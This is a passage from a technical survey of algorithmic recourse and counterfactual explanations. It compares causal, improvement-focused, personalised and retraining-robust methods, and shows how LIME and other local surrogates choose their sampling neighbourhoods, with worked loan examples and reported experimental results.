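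In an example from speed-dating data, one person had scores of 6 for fun and 7 for attractiveness, and a standard generator recommended raising fun to 7.32. CEILS recommended raising it only to 6.585, because its equations predicted that this would also raise attractiveness by 0.384. The smaller recommendation depends on the assumption that being more fun makes a person more attractive. If people instead find attractive dates more fun, the smaller change may not be enough.

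Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, changed the measure of distance instead:

$$\sum_{u}\text{dist}(x'_u,x_u)+\sum_{v}\text{dist}\bigl(x'_v,\,m_v(\text{pa}'_v)\bigr)$$

The program compares the features $u$, which have no known causes, with their original values. It compares the features $v$, which have known equations, with the values those equations predict from the rest of the changed case. An analyst who knows only some of the relations can put every feature without a known equation in the first sum.

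This measure can fail to account for how an individual differs from what the equations predict. With the applicant's age fixed, it would select an income of 40 and a debt of 6, which scores zero and fits the debt equation. But she owes 1.5 more than the equation predicts for her income. If that remains true, she will owe 7.5 and the bank will refuse her again, with a score of −0.15. Karimi and colleagues criticise the method for having no explicit abduction step, which would have kept the 1.5. They add that it penalises direct action on any feature in the second sum, such as paying off debt from savings. Mahajan and colleagues deal with this by moving such features to the first sum, but the search still returns target feature values rather than the easiest way to reach them.

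When the equations are unknown, Mahajan and colleagues offer two substitutes. One is to write penalties for simple rules, such as "age cannot fall". The other is to learn from examples. A variational autoencoder generates counterfactuals, and people label each one feasible or infeasible. Further training then adds the penalty

$$\sum_i\Bigl(o_i-\exp\bigl(-\lVert c_i-q_i\rVert^2\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

where $q_i$ is a labelled counterfactual, $o_i$ is 1 if it was feasible and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is the network's new output for the same person. The penalty pulls outputs towards feasible examples and away from infeasible ones. A user could also label changes that are possible in general but not for them, such as moving to another city when their family cannot.

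They compared these methods with CEM, a generator that uses an autoencoder to stay close to the data, on three datasets:

- **Simple-BN** is a simulated Bayesian network, a model in which each variable's distribution depends on its direct causes. It has three features, and the third must rise when the other two do.
- **Sangiovese** is a Bayesian network about grape quality, in which the number of bunches must rise and fall with the number of sprouts.
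- **Adult-Income** is the census data, with one rule that age cannot fall and another that more education requires a higher age.

All the methods nearly always got the desired prediction. CEM scored zero for obeying the rule on Simple-BN and about 40% on the other two datasets. The causal methods did better on all three, but the best one differed by dataset. Learning from examples did best on Simple-BN, the full equations on Sangiovese, and the simple penalties on Adult-Income. With 100 labels, the example-based method obeyed the age rule nearly 80% of the time.

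Mahajan and colleagues deliberately made the census test hard for methods that follow the data. They kept only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, so becoming younger appeared to lead to a high income. This shows that following dense regions of the data can lead a method to suggest an impossible change, but not how often this happens in ordinary data. A program applied the rule to produce the labels, so the experiment does not show how well people would label.

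A suggestion could obey the tested rule and still be infeasible. For an unmarried 41-year-old man whose race was recorded as "other", all six published examples from the causal methods respected the link between education and age, but they also changed his race to white and his marital status to married. CEM changed neither feature, but it gave him a master's degree while leaving his age at 41 or lowering it to 40.

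### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to these methods is that lenders rarely know the true causal graph, let alone the equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, a program can in general guarantee recourse only if it has the true equations, and that no amount or type of data can establish them.

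Suppose a randomised trial gives half of a group a new job, and in each half, 50% of the people end up owing 6 and 50% owing 10. Perhaps the job changes nobody's debt, or perhaps everyone who would have owed 10 now owes 6 and everyone who would have owed 6 now owes 10. Both explanations fit the trial, but someone who owes 10 would benefit from the new job only under the second. Following the same people before and after a job change would show which explanation is right only if nothing else about them had changed.

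Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success. They require the actions to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X')]\ \ge\ 0.5+\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f(X')]}$$

where $X'$ is the uncertain result of the actions, $f$ is the predicted probability of a good outcome, and the lender approves at 0.5. A larger $\gamma$ gives a wider safety margin. To apply the same idea to the bank's score, suppose each extra unit of income lowers debt by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a margin, the applicant needs a raise of 12. With a margin of two standard deviations, she needs 16.4.

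They offer two ways to estimate $X'$. The first uses Gaussian processes, which average over many possible equations instead of choosing one. This method makes a prediction for the individual, but assumes that the background terms are additive and normally distributed. The second assumes no particular form for the equations and estimates the average effect on similar people, those who share all the features that the action does not affect. A person who differs from that average may still be refused. Both methods assume that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden confounders.

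Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven features. They had written the equations behind the simulation, so they could check every recommendation. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked and, in brackets, the average size of the recommended changes as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Equations used | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
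|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| Best linear fit | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| Best non-linear fit | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Gaussian processes | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Average over similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

The 19% is a reason not to rely on a single fitted set of equations. The action that takes the least effort usually brings a person only just over the threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction leads to another refusal. The two probabilistic methods had a safety margin of 2.5 standard deviations and the single fits had none, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from simply adding a fixed margin to the single fits. Every method also had the correct graph, so the experiment did not test the effect of mistakes in the arrows.

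If only part of the graph is known, Karimi and colleagues suggest recommending only actions whose effects can be determined from that part, or working with upper and lower bounds on the effects. They leave both for later work. The loan example suggests that such bounds could be wide. If each extra unit of income might either lower or increase debt by 0.25, the necessary raise could be anywhere from 12 to 36, so only a raise of 36 is sure to be enough.

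Another approach is to infer the causal graph from data, as FCx does. But data alone often cannot determine which way an arrow points. Kaddour and colleagues note that a graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit the farmer's records as well as one in which rain causes slippery pavements. Choosing between them requires further assumptions or experimental evidence.

A defender of causal methods can answer that leaving out the causal model does not avoid causal assumptions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* repeats the point that using a counterfactual directly as advice assumes independent features, which is rarely realistic. That is a good reason to distrust the raise of 18, but it does not make the raise of 12 safer. If the applicant's debt does not respond to her income, a raise of 12 leaves her at −0.3, while a raise of 18 gets her the loan. A lender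 should not rely on an effect that reduces the change an applicant has to make unless it has good evidence for that effect.

### Getting accepted and getting better

Even a perfect causal model of the features can lead to bad advice, because changing a prediction does not always change the predicted outcome. The applicant could borrow 9 informally from her brother and pay off her recorded debt. Her score would rise to zero and the bank would approve her, but she would owe as much as before.

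König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a changed prediction *acceptance* and a changed real outcome *improvement*. In their example, a hospital admits untested visitors if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. Vaccination prevents most infections, and infection causes symptoms. The model predicts that everyone without symptoms is free of Covid, and hiding symptoms takes one-fifth as much effort as getting vaccinated, so the easiest recourse is something like taking cough drops. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 99.5% chance of being infected in this example, and hiding the symptoms would get them admitted without making them any less infectious.

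Their method, ICR, adds the real outcome $Y$ to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action $a$ for which

$$P(Y_{\text{after}}=1\mid do(a),\,x)\ \ge\ \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is now the required probability of improvement. Only causes of $Y$ can change it, so ICR never recommends hiding symptoms. The individual version needs all the structural equations, while a version for groups of similar people needs the graph and no hidden confounders.

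Improvement also makes acceptance likely. Suppose the model's average score after the action equals the true probability of improvement, $\gamma$, and it accepts scores above $t$. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so if a share $\eta$ is accepted, $\gamma\le\eta+(1-\eta)t$. Therefore

$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $t=0.5$, at least 90% get accepted. For groups, the best possible predictor trained on the original data meets the condition if the action keeps people within the range of those data. For individuals, the guarantee requires a predictor that also uses the person's record from before the action.

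König and colleagues compared ICR with nearest counterfactuals and with the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues, which aims only at acceptance. The table gives results from two larger simulations. One is about hiring programmers, and the other, inspired by a real Covid screening model, includes several causes and symptoms of infection. Both causal methods had a target of 95%. "Refitted models" are other models trained on the same data with similar accuracy.

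| Simulation | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by refitted models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | ICR | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid | ICR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

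In the hiring simulation, the acceptance methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). ICR recommended getting a degree or more experience. In a third simulation, where every feature was a cause of the outcome and nobody could game the model, causal recourse still produced improvement only about half the time, because it targeted a score of 0.5, which in that simulation meant a 50% chance of the real outcome.

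König and colleagues argue that improvement is better for both sides. An employer that promises to accept applicants who make cosmetic changes commits itself to hiring unqualified people. If it promises nothing, applicants may find that a new model gives their changes no weight. The programmer results support this argument, but in the Covid simulation, refitted models accepted people slightly more often after acceptance-focused actions than after ICR's. Those models were trained on the original data, in which symptoms were still informative. A model retrained after many visitors had started hiding their symptoms would rely on symptoms less.

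ICR requires more effort from applicants, about 100 times as much as causal recourse in the hiring simulation. Someone who is already a good programmer but has a sparse profile might reasonably prefer to add commits. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable. ICR needs more causal knowledge than the methods it replaces, including knowledge of what causes the outcome itself. Those causes are hard to specify when the outcome is as vague as being a good employee.

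Improvement-focused advice also does not help someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a model rates a visitor as a high Covid risk because of a spurious association with their country of origin. ICR would recommend vaccination but not mention the country, because country of origin does not cause infection. König and colleagues therefore recommend also showing a counterfactual that changes only the country.

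## Personal costs, real actions and changes over time

A causal model can predict that a raise of 12 would get the loan applicant approved, but not whether she can get that raise. Two people with identical records may have very different options. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that advises a customer to cut monthly spending, unaware that a recent illness has left the customer with high medical bills.

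Universal rules, such as the rule that nobody gets younger, cannot capture this. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, therefore give each person $u$ their own action set inside the universal one, and their own cost function:

$$\text{cost}_u(a)=\sum_i w_{u,i}\,\text{cost}_i(a_i)$$

The sum is over the features that this person can change, and $w_{u,i}$ is how hard they find it to change feature $i$. The action set rules some changes out entirely, while the weights represent preferences that only make some changes less attractive.

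Suppose the applicant has savings of 5 and cannot change her income or age. If the bank records the income problem as a hard limit, the search correctly finds no recourse, because paying off 5 of debt leaves her at −0.4. If the bank instead records it as a difficulty weight of 100, the search returns a plan to pay off 5 and earn 8 more, since no easier change is valid.

### Asking people what they can change

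In *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints*, Afrabandpey and Spranger (2022) ask each user to give every feature a difficulty value. A version of DiCE then multiplies the feature's part of the distance by that value. If the loan applicant rates income at 2 and debt at 1, earning 18 more has a distance of 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 and paying off 9 has a distance of 2.25, so the search now favors reducing her debt.

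Their program handles causal rules separately, by rejecting gradient steps. An expert states rules that pair two features, such as "more education means a higher age". Before each step, the program checks the direction of both changes and cancels the change to education if education would rise while age stayed the same or fell. This applies the rule during the search, whereas DiCE filters afterwards. But because the program checks only direction, it would accept a counterfactual that adds a degree and only a few days of age.

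Afrabandpey and Spranger then asked people to rank counterfactuals without knowing which method had produced them. Counterfactuals that used the causal rules ranked significantly better for feasibility and desirability than those from plain DiCE. Adding the users' own difficulty values improved satisfaction a little more, but the gain in desirability was not significant. This may be because people struggle to put numbers on effort.

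Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, avoid asking for numbers. They sample many plausible cost functions and look for a set of options $S$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_w\Bigl[\min_{s\in S}\ \text{cost}_w(s)\Bigr]$$

The minimum is there because a person needs only one option that suits them. Suppose the applicant is equally likely to find income twice as hard to change as debt, or debt twice as hard to change as income. In the first case, the income plan costs 3.6 and the debt plan 2.25. In the second, the income plan costs 1.8 and the debt plan 4.5. Offering only the income plan has an expected cost of 2.7, but offering both lowers it to about 2.0.

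PEAR, the method of De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, learns costs from a series of choices. It shows two to four plans, asks the user to pick one, and updates its estimate of their weights $w$. It assumes that the user picks plan $I$ from the set $O$ with probability

$$P(I\mid w)=\frac{\exp(-\lambda\,C(I\mid w))}{\sum_{I'\in O}\exp(-\lambda\,C(I'\mid w))}$$

where $C$ is the plan's cost and a larger $\lambda$ means more consistent choices. With $\lambda=1$, an applicant who finds income harder to change would pick the debt plan 79% of the time, and one who finds debt harder would pick it 6% of the time. If she picks the debt plan, the probability that she finds income harder rises from 50% to 93%. PEAR can also learn that one change makes another easier, as when a degree makes it easier to get a raise.

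De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users with randomly generated weights. After ten questions, its plans for the census data had an average cost of 147, compared with 286 for FARE, the non-interactive method it extends. PEAR found recourse for all of these users and FARE for 90%. On Give Me Some Credit, the average cost was 100 for PEAR and 162 for FARE. FACE, which needs a path through the data, found recourse for only 15% of users on the census data and 24% on Give Me Some Credit. The simulated users chose according to the formula PEAR assumes, so the reduction in cost could be smaller for real people.

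*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) uses a more cautious search that considers every cost function still consistent with the user's answers. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an interface for this kind of questioning that lets users express preferences only about features the algorithm has selected.

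People may find it easier to state hard limits than preferences. Budde and colleagues cite a study by Koh, Kim and Jo (2024), in which blocking features or setting ranges for them reduced users' frustration, while assigning priorities increased mental effort.

### What personal limits do to recourse

Budde and colleagues measured how applying such limits affects a search. They propose asking people beforehand which features they can change, and perhaps having them rank or score those features by how hard they are to change. They had no answers from real people, so they generated answers at random.

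Their main dataset contains simulated loan applications, in which people can in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They count a suggestion as plausible if the resulting case is at least as likely under the data as the person's original case. They used two solvers. The "oracle" uses the true causal equations, searches a grid of actions for each person and accepts only plausible results. iCARMA consists of neural networks that, once trained, produce recommendations quickly for anyone, and it penalizes implausible results.

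| Features each person can change | Oracle: valid | iCARMA: valid | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The average cost of the oracle's valid suggestions rose only from 0.057 to 0.077. But this average leaves out everyone who no longer had a valid suggestion, so it understates the burden of the limits.

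The oracle's failures came mostly from the plausibility requirement. Without it, the oracle found a valid change for 87.6% of people who could change only one feature, up from 22.0%, but the average cost was 1.75 times as high. Changing only one feature often produces an unusual combination of features, which the requirement rules out.

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Budde and colleagues had to estimate the causal equations. When each person could change only a random subset of the four actionable features, iCARMA's validity fell from 88% to 75% and its plausibility from 96% to 89%.

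Preferences reduced validity less than hard limits did. On the simulated loans, adding rankings left the oracle's validity at 95.9% and iCARMA's above 99%. As intended, the share of people whose iCARMA recommendations included changing their least preferred feature fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%. However, iCARMA's plausibility fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%, depending on how steeply costs rose with rank. Random hard limits had reduced it to about the same level, 60%, although Budde and colleagues describe the trade-offs from preferences as milder.

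With rankings, between 39% and 49% of people still received recommendations from the oracle to change their least preferred feature, down from 61% without rankings. These recommendations are useless to people who cannot change that feature, but a bank that asks only for rankings would count them as successes.

The same problem can hide unfairness. In a further simulation, Budde and colleagues let each person change just two of the four features. People with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change income and savings, while those with a "non-privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change loan amount and duration. The researchers assigned race at random, with no effect on any other feature, then gave the privileged profile to 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people. Non-white people got costlier and less plausible recommendations, and non-white women fared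 worst. An audit based on the assumption that everyone could change all four features would have missed the racial gap. Because the profiles are invented, the result shows how an audit can fail but is not an estimate of real disparities.

### Four assumptions behind a suggested change

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions behind advice such as "earn 48".

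One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to a real action. The loan applicant could reach an income of 48 by changing jobs or by waiting for raises, and these have different side effects. Suppose the bank's model also rewards time in the current job, and 0.2 of her present score comes from it. If she took a new job at 48, she would lose that 0.2 and be refused with a score of −0.2. Under the original formula, if she waits three years for raises, her age adds 0.18 to her score, so an income of 44.4 is enough.

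Another is that the data show how to compare the costs of different changes. Measured in this bank's typical spreads, earning 18 more is a smaller change than paying off 9. If a second lender used the same formula but its customers' incomes had a spread of only 6, the distance for income would be 3 instead of 1.8. That lender would advise her to pay off debt, although her situation is the same.

The third assumption is that features matter only to this decision. Paying off 9 might use up savings that the applicant needs for rent, while a better-paid job would help her in many ways besides getting the loan. Barocas and colleagues add that people may change features the explanation leaves out. If the explanation mentions only income, she has no way to know that leaving her job could count against her.

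The last concerns the model, which should be stable, have only two outcomes and never penalise someone for going further in the recommended direction. The bank's formula meets the third condition, since earning 50 instead of 48 can only help. A model that scores people with two to four years in their job above people with five or more would violate it. The two-outcome condition may not hold. If the bank charges a high interest rate for scores from zero and a lower one for scores from 0.5, an income of 48 gets the applicant the expensive loan. She would need 58 for the cheaper one, which the explanation omits.

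A lender could avoid some of these mistakes by learning about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. Unlike a lawyer, the lender has no duty to act in her interest, and could choose the advice that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Asking her which features she can change is less intrusive than searching her social media, but her answers still reveal something about her circumstances. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, since false answers lead to unsuitable advice. An applicant may not do so if she fears that the lender will use her answers against her.

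### When the bank retrains its model

Lenders routinely retrain credit models, so it is risky to assume that a model will stay the same. Ferrario and Loi use the term "unfortunate counterfactual event" for cases where a person follows the advice in full but the retrained model still rejects them.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for changes that will still work after a modest update. Their method, ROAR, solves

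$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x'),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x')$$

where $w$ holds the model's weights, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed shifts in them, $\ell$ penalises missing approval and $c$ is the cost. The program finds the shift that does most damage to the current suggestion, adjusts the suggestion to withstand it, and repeats until the result settles.

Suppose retraining could move each of the bank's three weights by up to 10%. In the worst case for the loan applicant, they become 0.045 for income, −0.11 for debt and 0.054 for age. If she changes only her income, it has to reach 59.6 instead of 48, so she needs a 64% larger raise.

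Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real changes in data: a corrected version of the German credit data, small-business loans from different years, and students from a different school. They generated suggestions for a model trained on the original data, then checked them against a model trained on the changed data. The table gives the share that still worked under a new logistic regression model, with the average total change in brackets.

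| Method | Corrected data | Different years | Different school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 54% (1.02) | 31% (3.57) | 29% (8.37) |
| Integer program of Ustun and colleagues | 53% (0.85) | 16% (1.50) | 43% (5.29) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.13) | 98% (3.14) | 67% (10.88) |

Nearly all the suggestions had worked under the original model, so testing them only on that model would not have revealed the problem. ROAR's suggestions required two to four times as much change as the integer program's, although Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR does not substantially increase costs. For neural networks, ROAR relies on a linear approximation from LIME, and only 78% of its suggestions on the German credit data worked even before retraining.

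In other tests, the suggestions required much larger changes. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), ROAR changed at least half of the features, and its suggestions were up to 30 times as far from the starting case as those of the paper's own method. With a neural network, the average distance could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset, so hardly anyone could follow the advice, even if it remained valid after retraining.

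A safety margin requires applicants to do more now in case the lender later changes its model. Wachter and colleagues suggested a contract instead, in which the lender promises to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. This moves the risk to the lender, which may have to approve people its updated model predicts will default. Ferrario and Loi point out that nobody has worked out how such contracts would operate for a company with hundreds of requests. They propose that lenders use their records of past counterfactuals when retraining their models.

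### When the person's situation moves

A promise helps only if the applicant can reach the promised profile, and her other features may change while she works towards it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with the model held fixed. Suppose interest adds 1 to the loan applicant's debt each year. That lowers her score by 0.10 a year, while getting older raises it by 0.06. If she takes three years to raise her income, she will need an income of 50.4 instead of 48.

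A small margin only delays the problem. If the bank tells her to earn 49, the advice still works after one year, but not after two. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any margin of fixed size, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. They also prove that advice for one individual cannot be optimal in general if chance affects their future, because nobody can predict the chance events.

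Recalculating the advice later does not solve this either. In their example, Alice is refused a loan and starts a degree because the bank recommended one. If the requirements have changed by the time she graduates, the bank can give her new advice, but following it will also take time, and the requirements may change again before she finishes.

Their alternative forecasts the person's future by sampling many possible versions of it at the time the action should take effect. The program finds the version in which the current suggestion does worst and adjusts the suggestion until it works there too. The margin then depends on how much the person's situation is likely to change, not on a number fixed in advance.

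To test existing methods, De Toni and colleagues simulated 10,000 people over 100 time steps and trained a neural network on the first step. They computed suggestions for 250 people the network rejected, then checked whether those suggestions would still work if people carried them out later. Methods with fixed margins failed more often as the trend grew stronger, while the forecasting method was less affected. The researchers knew the true causal equations in these simulations, but a bank would have to estimate how wages, debts and prices will change. It would also have to run a separate search for each length of time an applicant might need.

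## How local surrogates choose which inputs to imitate

The methods described so far search for a changed case that gets a better prediction. A local surrogate instead imitates the black box on a neighbourhood of changed cases. The choice of neighbourhood can reverse the resulting explanation, even for a function of one variable.

### One curve, opposite slopes

Suppose the black box computes $f(x)=x^3-x$ and the case to explain is $x=0$. An analyst samples inputs evenly from $-r$ to $r$ and fits a straight line by least squares. Since $f(-x)=-f(x)$, the best line passes through the origin, and its slope is the average of $x\,f(x)$ divided by the average of $x^2$. Over this range $x^2$ averages $r^2/3$ and $x^4$ averages $r^4/5$, so

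$$\text{slope}=\frac{r^4/5-r^2/3}{r^2/3}=\frac{3r^2}{5}-1$$

The usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's output that the line reproduces. Here it is

$$R^2=\frac{(3r^2/5-1)^2\;r^2/3}{r^6/7-2r^4/5+r^2/3}$$

| Radius $r$ | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | +4.4 | 0.78 |

The curve falls as it passes through 0 and then turns upwards on the right. Moving from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output to −0.375, while moving to 2 raises it to 6. Each slope is the correct least-squares fit for its own range, but the two slopes have opposite signs.

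Choosing the radius with the highest fidelity can give a slope with the wrong sign near the input. An analyst who tried radii of 1, 2 and 3 and kept the one with the highest $R^2$ would report a slope of +4.4, even though any small increase from 0 lowers the output. For very wide ranges, $R^2$ rises further, towards 0.84.

Poyiadzi and colleagues saw the same reversal with a neural network trained on the "half-moons" data, whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They sampled points evenly within circles of different sizes around one case and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones. They then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. The average coefficient still changed sign as the radius grew, so the reversal was not an accident of one sample.

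They describe the choice of radius as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. In their experiments, a smaller radius reduced coverage but generally allowed a surrogate of the same complexity to match the black box better, or a simpler one to match it equally well. They propose fitting surrogates over a range of radii, rather than choosing one, and showing the user how the coefficients and accuracy change. For the cubic, the user would see the coefficient change sign at a radius of 1.29. The cubic also shows that fidelity need not fall steadily as coverage grows.

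### Where LIME takes its samples

Published descriptions of LIME disagree about something basic. In their comparison of surrogate methods, Poyiadzi and colleagues write that LIME samples from a normal distribution centred on the case being explained. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, write that the distribution has the mean and standard deviation of the data, whatever the case. (Laugel and Renard are authors of both papers.)

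For tables of data, the second description is much closer to what the program does by default. The documentation of LIME lists an option called `sample_around_instance`. Unless the user turns it on, the centre is the mean of each feature in the training data. The source code, *lime tabular*, adds a complication: the option works only if the user also turns off "discretisation", the sorting of continuous features into bands, which is on by default. With the standard settings, LIME does the following:

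1. It divides the training values of each feature into quarters.
2. For each new input, it picks one quarter per feature, in proportion to how many training cases fall there, and draws a value from within that quarter.
3. It records the black box's outputs for these inputs.
4. It replaces each feature with a 1 if the value lies in the same quarter as the case's own value, and with a 0 otherwise.
5. It weights the inputs by how many 1s they have and fits a weighted sum to the 1s and 0s.

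The new inputs therefore come from all over the training data, and only the weights make the surrogate local. They do so weakly. If $m$ of the $d$ features lie in a different quarter from the case's, the default weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\times 0.75^2\,d}\right)$$

which is 1 for an input that matches on every feature and 0.41 for one that matches on none. Apart from sampling noise, everyone whose features fall in the same quarters gets the same explanation.

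A coefficient from this procedure compares quarters rather than measuring a slope. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, with enough samples, the default coefficients follow an explicit formula based on the program's settings and averages of the black box's output. For a weighted sum like the bank's, each coefficient is the feature's weight times the difference between its average in the case's quarter and its average in the other three. Suppose the loan applicant's income is in the lowest quarter, where the average is 22, and the average elsewhere is 46. LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.05 × (22 − 46) = −1.2. The coefficient is negative because her income is low, even though raising it would help her.

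Turning discretisation off restores ordinary slopes, but the samples still come from around the mean, and the weights only partly shift their centre towards the case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives a formula for this weighted centre. By this formula, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and LIME's default kernel width of $0.75\sqrt d$, the centre lies 63% of the way from the applicant to the average customer for the bank's three features, and 85% of the way for ten features.

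### How wide the kernel should be

The kernel width sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose the inputs to the earlier cubic have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and discretisation is off. At the default width of 0.75, the weighted inputs follow a bell curve with variance 0.36, and the fitted slope is 3 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.08, with an $R^2$ of 0.01. A user would conclude that $x$ hardly matters. A width of 0.25 gives a slope of −0.82, and a width of 3 gives +1.7.

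Garreau and von Luxburg analysed how the kernel width affects explanations when the black box is a weighted sum, which ought to be the easiest case. They kept LIME's quarters but measured distance between the original values. Each average coefficient is proportional to the true weight of its feature, but the factor of proportionality depends on the kernel width and can be zero, so changing the width can make an important feature vanish from the explanation.

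Their formula can even give a coefficient the wrong sign. Suppose a normally distributed feature has a positive weight $a$, and the case lies half a standard deviation above the mean, in the quarter of the distribution that runs from 0 to 0.67 standard deviations. The coefficient is −0.11$a$ at a kernel width of 0.5, zero at about 0.69, and +0.13$a$ at 1. The sign changes because the coefficient compares the case's quarter with everything outside it. A narrow kernel gives most of the outside weight to values just above the quarter, which score higher, while a wide kernel gives more weight to the many values below it.

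The default program avoids this failure because it measures distance by counting mismatched quarters. When the model being explained is a weighted sum, the surrogate's coefficients stay the same at any kernel width, unless the kernel is so narrow that inputs outside the case's quarters hardly count. Then there is nothing left to compare, and the best fit is a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate generally keeps some error however many samples it uses, because its inputs are 1s and 0s, which cannot represent a slope within a quarter.

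Without discretisation, a narrow kernel should give the tangent to the curve, but it can make every coefficient zero instead. This happened when Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, used a width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on measurements of wines. LIME had drawn its inputs without regard to the width, so almost all of them were too far away to have much effect on the fit, and nearly all the weight fell on the case being explained. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

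Gaudel and colleagues' remedy is to draw the inputs at the scale of the chosen width and weight them equally. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the model's true slopes at the case being explained. But a random forest's output is a series of flat steps, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues accept that their method's answer is useless for random forests, and suggest a larger width or a surrogate made of rules.

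### Other neighbourhoods

The comparison by Poyiadzi and colleagues covers five more methods. They all aim to explain one prediction, but they collect different information from the black box. The table shows the default version of LIME for tabular data.

| Method | Inputs | Weights | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random combinations of values from across the training data | Number of features in the same quarter as the case | How the case's quarters compare with the others |
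| LS, also called GSLS | An even sample around the nearest input with a different prediction | Equal | The direction of the nearest part of the decision boundary |
| LORE | Inputs similar to the case, some with the same prediction and some with a different one | Equal | Rules that separate the two predictions near the case |
| LEAP | A bell curve around the case, along the main directions in which nearby data vary | Closeness along those directions | The response to changes that are typical of nearby data |
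| PALEX | Copies of the case with random features replaced by values from the data | How often the input and the case share frequent patterns | The response to replacements, mainly where the resulting input shares common patterns with the case |
| KernelSHAP | Copies of the case with each possible subset of features replaced | Number of features kept | Each feature's share of the gap between this output and the average output |

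**The nearest boundary.** Laugel and colleagues, who developed LS, used LIME to explain a random forest on the half-moons data and drew the boundary that each surrogate implied. The surrogate boundaries for three cases in different places had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each case. The features that mattered across the whole dataset had hidden the ones that mattered locally.

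LS therefore starts by finding a nearby counterfactual, sampling inside a ball around the case and enlarging the ball until it finds an input with a different prediction. It then samples evenly around that input and fits the surrogate there. For the loan applicant, the search should end near an income of 35.8, a debt of 8.1 and an age of 37, the closest approved case in straight-line distance. About half the inputs around that point are approved, so a linear surrogate can recover the bank's weights in the right proportions from yes-or-no decisions alone, unlike one fitted only to the refusals close to the applicant. The surrogate has the same weakness as nearest counterfactuals, because it describes a part of the boundary that she could reach only by becoming seven years older.

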